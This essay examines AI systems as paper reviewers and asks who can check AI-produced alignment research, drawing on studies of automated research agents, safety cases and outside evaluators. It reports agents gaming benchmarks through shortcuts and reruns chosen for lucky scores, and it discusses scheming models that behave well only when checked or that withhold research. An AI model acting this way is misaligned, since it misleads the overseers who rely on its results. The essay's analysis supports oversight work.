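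Later models differ just as much. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers. Four of them gave 80 to 99 per cent of the papers a weak accept or better, while the other two did so for 7 to 17 per cent. If a conference relied on one model's verdicts, its choice of model would determine its acceptance rate. The models also ranked the papers differently, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.66, so using rankings instead of raw scores would correct for differences in generosity but wouldn't remove the disagreement.

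These disagreements don't contradict Wei's finding about shared errors, because reviewers can differ widely in how harsh they are, and even in how they rank papers, yet all overlook the same missing experiment.

Checking research also involves practical work, such as finding the right data file or working out why a program won't run. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the success rate in reproducing published results was 94 per cent for teams without AI, 91 per cent for AI-assisted teams and about 37 per cent for AI-led teams. The AI-led teams would surely do better with current models, but the teams without AI did so well that AI help had little to add.

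### Is agreement with human reviewers a fair test?

Many studies judge an AI reviewer by how closely its scores match human scores, and the best models now do better than people on this test. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares how well a model and a single human reviewer predict the average score of two other humans. On 99 conference papers, the correlation with that average was 0.44 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.23 for the single human. On another 119, it was 0.32 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.14 for the single human.

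Beating the human figures is a modest achievement because they are so low. The NeurIPS committees rejected half of each other's accepted papers, so a model that agreed with one committee would often disagree with the other. A model that predicts the average reviewer well may also have learned to favor things that reviewers like but shouldn't.

Some measures of agreement even reward a reviewer for having no opinion. *Style over Substance?* (2026) measures how far each score is from the average of the other human reviewers. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human reviewers better than they agreed with each other (0.882 against 0.835). But if two reviewers give a paper an average of 5 out of 10 and a third gives it a 3 because she has found a serious flaw, she is two points from their average, while a program that gives every paper a 5 matches it exactly. *Style over Substance?*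 itself warns that the measure also can't show whether a model favours certain kinds of English.

The wording of the question matters too. GPT-6 Astra's ratings were no better than chance at separating accepted ICLR papers from rejected ones. But when asked where each paper stood relative to the others, the model ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 72 per cent of the time.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes judging AI reviewers by whether they catch planted errors instead of by how well they imitate people. This is a better test of correctness because the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Human judgement isn't a safe standard even for fairly concrete questions. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a comparison in which an AI agent and a human audit agreed on 86 per cent of 340 statistical claims. A third check, used to settle the disagreements, found that both had made mistakes.

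Planted errors can't test how well an AI reviewer judges a paper's importance, because researchers can't make a paper less important by a known amount. Agreement with specialists is probably the best measure available, as long as the specialists have written down their reasons and the researchers compare those as well as the scores.

### Which seats an AI reviewer can fill

The best use for an AI reviewer is to check whether a paper's numbers, methods and claims are consistent with each other and with its code. Models do this cheaply and without fatigue, and a person can verify each objection by reading the passage it refers to. At AAAI's price, reviewing all 166 FARS papers would have cost less than $166. The AI reviewer should list specific problems but not give a score, because the evidence for its scores is much weaker than the evidence for its criticisms.

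An AI reviewer could also replace one of several general referees. Suppose a paper has ten serious problems and an AI reviewer finds six. A second model also finds six, but five are the same, so together they find seven. If the second reviewer is instead a specialist who finds only three problems, two of them new, the total is eight. The specialist is the better second reviewer in this example, even though she finds fewer problems on her own. An editor with money for more AI reviews should still use a different model, but should count the two models' lists as one reviewer's report.

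AI reviewers are a poor choice for the only specialist seat, because one of the main reasons they made false criticisms was that they didn't know a subfield's methods. They can't take a patient's seat either, for the same reason that a simulated patient can't. An editor also has to decide whether a sound paper is worth its readers' time, and Turner (2026) argues in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that this decision should be made by a person who can be held to account. He holds this view even though he thinks King and Worthington's results show that AI can do more of the work of improving papers than he had proposed. Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that AI reviewers can be manipulated, which is another reason not to let one decide alone.

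In the hospital study of heart-failure patients, a good model might well flag that some patients could have been readmitted before their check-up was due, because its training data includes epidemiologists' papers on this kind of bias. Flagging this could be enough to save the study, but the model could not count those patients until someone gave it the ward records.

King and Worthington suggest that journals publish an official review prompt. Authors would use it to revise their papers, then submit the final AI review with a letter explaining where they still disagree with it. The editor would run a second, secret prompt and call in human reviewers for hard cases. This would remove many mistakes before anyone had to read the papers. But an author, or an AI system writing papers by the hundred, could keep revising until the AI review contained no more objections. The remaining problems would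 be ones that such models fail to detect, and the secret prompt might not reveal them if it runs on a model with the same weaknesses.

A paper in which AI reviewers find no problems might therefore never look like a hard case. Editors could guard against this by sending a random sample of such papers to human specialists with access to the code and data. The specialists would catch some of the problems the models missed, and the journal would begin to learn how often the models miss them.

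## Who can review the research that AI systems do on AI safety?

A journal can find out how often its AI reviewers miss mistakes by sending some of the papers they pass to human specialists. This check is harder in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. AI systems now do some of this research, so a model may produce a study of how to make a similar model honest. The specialists who could check the study often work for the company that owns the model.

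Mistakes can also stay hidden for longer. A hospital that sends its heart-failure patients useless reminders will see within months that readmissions haven't fallen. A company that wrongly concludes a new model is safe may discover the mistake only after releasing the model or using it to build the next one. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a June 2026 report in which Anthropic warned that if AI systems come to improve themselves, faults that are rare at first might become common and harder to explain, until people could no longer control the systems.

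AI systems already do much of the work inside these companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so the figure is partly an AI-produced result, and it covers all AI development, not just safety. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026.

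### Judging the research or judging the researcher

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can work through its claims, or can ask about the reputations of the professors who wrote it and who reviewed it. Most people do some of both. A manager who checks an employee's code might catch honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee hid on purpose. Her check is usually good enough because she has reason to think the employee isn't hiding any.

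An AI system may have learned to write whatever its evaluators reward, including work that appeals to their biases. Reviewers can still collect evidence about the system itself. For example, if people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives some idea of how far to trust it on level 3. Researchers can also study the model's internal workings.

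Both methods could fail if the model is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Such a model might behave well whenever people can check. Carlsmith adds that it might also withhold good research, which referees would then be unable to review.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that review could fail even without scheming. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice, so the remaining ones are mostly those that people miss. Suppose a model's drafts contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and training removes 90 per cent of the obvious errors but only 10 per cent of the subtle ones, leaving 8 obvious and 18 subtle. A reviewer who catches errors at those same rates would have found 74 of the original 100, but now finds only 9 of the remaining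 26.

In this example the research has improved, since 17 errors get past the reviewer instead of 26. Bowkis and colleagues think AI-produced alignment research could contain more errors after review than human research does, but that depends on how many errors training removes. Overconfidence is the more certain danger, because a reviewer who finds only nine errors may think few remain.

### Research with a score

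Carlsmith thinks reviewers can most easily check work that aims to improve a clear number, which he calls "number-go-up" research. He thinks they can check ordinary experiments ("normal science") fairly well and have the most trouble with arguments that nobody can test or prove ("conceptual research").

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave AI agents at Anthropic a problem where results could be scored with a single number. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. To imitate that situation, the team used a small language model to label training examples, often wrongly, for a larger one. They scored each training method by how much of the performance gap it recovered. For example, if the small model gets 60 per cent of test questions right and the larger one would get 80 per cent after training on correct labels, a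 method that brings the larger model to 75 per cent has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The comparison was uneven because the agents worked a combined 800 hours and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them adapt their methods to the test.

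The results held up only partly on new material. The best method also worked on mathematics and computer code, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. The team also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method gained half a point, which could have been chance.

The agents also raised their scores without solving the problem. In the mathematics task, for instance, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so they could score well while ignoring the small model's labels. The researchers had worked hard to prevent such shortcuts but predicted none of the ones the agents found. They now recommend testing every method on data the agents have never seen. An outside engineer could do this with the team's released code and a new dataset, even without understanding why the method worked.

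Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, because the methods may become too strange for people to follow.

### When people can't read all the methods

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the more practical task of finding ways to correct ten faults in small open models through training. The faults included deception and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents proposed 1,601 methods and tried to improve the models' scores on several public benchmarks for each fault.

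For all ten faults, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly held up in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI system invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and grades the response.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The team doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each AI score was the best of about 150 attempts.

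At an hour per method, one person would have needed about forty working weeks to review everything the agents proposed. The team instead inspected examples from each benchmark by hand and left most of the checking to AI monitors. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method without any results. This is a good rule for any AI-produced study, because the system can't invent a reason for its choices after seeing how they turned out. One monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed or if the paper left out anything a reader would need to repeat the work.

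After the runs, a further check flagged 39 methods (2.4 per cent) as cheating, mostly because an agent had rerun the same method to get a better score by chance. The team reported none of these methods, but nobody knows how much cheating the check missed. Claude models also proposed the methods, checked the code, ran the audits and graded them, so a blind spot they share could have affected every stage.

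A human statistician would probably ask about side effects. The team rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, yet the reported methods lowered instruction-following scores in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. They passed because the tests were so small that the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it is hard to explain all ten by chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check can rule out a collapse in ability but can't show that ability is unchanged.

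In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65 per cent on the Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the model Anthropic released. This resembles the arrangement that worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which each generation of AI helps to make the next one safe. A high audit score would offer little reassurance if the auditor shared the model's faults.

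### Experiments and safety cases

Other researchers can check ordinary experiments by repeating them and testing rival explanations, even though these experiments don't produce a single score. One of Carlsmith's examples is a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, who found that language models trained on insecure code became misaligned more generally. If an AI system had produced this result, an independent machine-learning team could review it by training another copy of the model on secure code, to see whether the flaws in the code caused the change. A psychologist could ask whether the test questions really measured misalignment. The reviewers would need the training data, a model they could retrain, and all of its answers, not only the most striking ones.

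Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this kind of review, because researchers can run experiments on AI models quickly and can look inside them much more easily than neuroscientists can look inside a brain. But reviewers often don't get the material they need. In *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems, mostly in computing. The developers of 20 had released code, but only nine had released the random seeds or execution records that a reviewer would need to reproduce a run.

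A safety case, which is a company's argument that a model is safe enough to use, is much harder to review. It combines many studies into one judgement about risk. Carlsmith classes this as at least partly conceptual work, like philosophy or long-range forecasting, where people have a poor record of settling disagreements.

Bowkis and colleagues are especially concerned about studies that share an assumption. A safety case based on such studies could be badly wrong even if every study is competent. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is scheming, then reads ten studies that found no sign of it. Each study would certainly find nothing if the model were honest, and would have a 50 per cent chance of finding nothing if it were scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 9,200. If they all rest on the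 same assumption and would all fail together, the chance is still about 1 in 19.

Reviewers of a safety case need the unfavourable results and a list of the assumptions behind each study. Safety engineers would be useful reviewers because they already have methods for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on each other. The panel should also include people who disagree with the company about how AI models work, since they are the most likely to question an assumption that everyone at the company takes for granted.

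Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can first do large amounts of experimental work, and that people can use it to find better ways of checking the conceptual work. Wen and Chen's experiments make the first step look plausible, at least for problems with good benchmarks. A reader replying to *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong doubts that alignment can keep up with AI capabilities. The reader argues that companies can judge progress in capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, but can judge alignment only by fallible human opinion.

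### Can AI help people judge work beyond their own expertise?

Scalable oversight means using AI help to judge work that a person could not judge alone. An AI system might break a long argument into questions that people can answer, or two systems might argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory this way, however well the task was divided. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the smaller questions will still need expert judgement. Someone also has to combine the answers, and current methods don't deal well with answers that depend on one another.

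The closest recent test on real research tasks is Chen and colleagues' use of monitors, which made it practical to check far more code than the team could have read. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the monitors helped a person reach better judgements. Brodeur and colleagues measured something like this in a social-science experiment, and the results for AI-assisted teams were disappointing. Those teams used older models, but the result is a reason to test AI help before relying on it.

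Carlsmith suggests such a test, as do Bowkis and colleagues. Researchers could take a finished project that is too recent to be in a model's training data, then see whether non-specialists with AI help reach the right result. For example, physicists who don't work on string theory could try to reproduce a new result in that field. Bowkis and colleagues also propose an exercise in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another tries to find them with AI help. This would measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, which is missing from the automated alignment studies.

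### Who could do the reviewing?

A company's own researchers are the obvious first reviewers. They can see the code, the failed runs and the unreleased models, and they can start the same day. But a finding that delays a release could cost their employer a lot of money, and their manager may have written the safety case.

Outside researchers are more independent, but they need access to the company. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR interviewed employees and analysed about 11 weeks of internal data. METR concluded that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier.

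Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on missing evidence, which is much better than removing the evidence without telling readers. But METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second group of experts should see it.

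METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models. A group that needs a company's permission to do its next study may hesitate to offend that company. Also, METR was measuring the speed of AI development in this case, not checking whether Claude's safety research was correct.

Government institutes have no model to sell, and a company may be more willing to share trade secrets with them than with a rival. The paper by Bowkis and colleagues shows that such an institute can employ people who understand the technical problems. But unless a law requires access, an institute sees only what a company agrees to show. Governments may also want their country's AI companies to succeed. Chan and Huamani note that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

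Specialists from other fields can fill particular gaps, as the statistician and the safety engineer would in the examples above. They are less likely to share the assumptions of people who build AI models, but they may not know how these models tend to fail. Confidentiality agreements could also stop them from discussing a problem with colleagues who would recognise it.

Few people could check a safety case, but the public would bear much of the harm from a bad one. The public has a stronger claim to help decide how much risk is acceptable than to review the case itself. A company whose rivals are about to release a new model might accept a 1 in 19 chance that its own model is scheming, while most other people might not. People outside the company need to know the estimate to dispute that decision.

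### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He also wanted them to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. In November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed putting this into law, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to control the overall pace of development. By then Anthropic had voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had encouraged similar steps across the industry.

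In response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

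Karpf's objection is strongest against the voluntary scheme, because a company that invites evaluators can also stop inviting them. A law could fix this if it let someone other than the company choose the evaluators and protected their access when they reported unfavorable findings. It would also have to specify who decides what they can publish. If a company needs to keep some evidence secret, a government institute could read the full report and state publicly whether the missing parts would change its conclusions.

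Anthropic says the evaluators will verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as Claude's share of research, but it doesn't mention checking the research itself. They could start by listing the AI-produced studies that a safety case depends on, then repeating a random sample with different models and new data.
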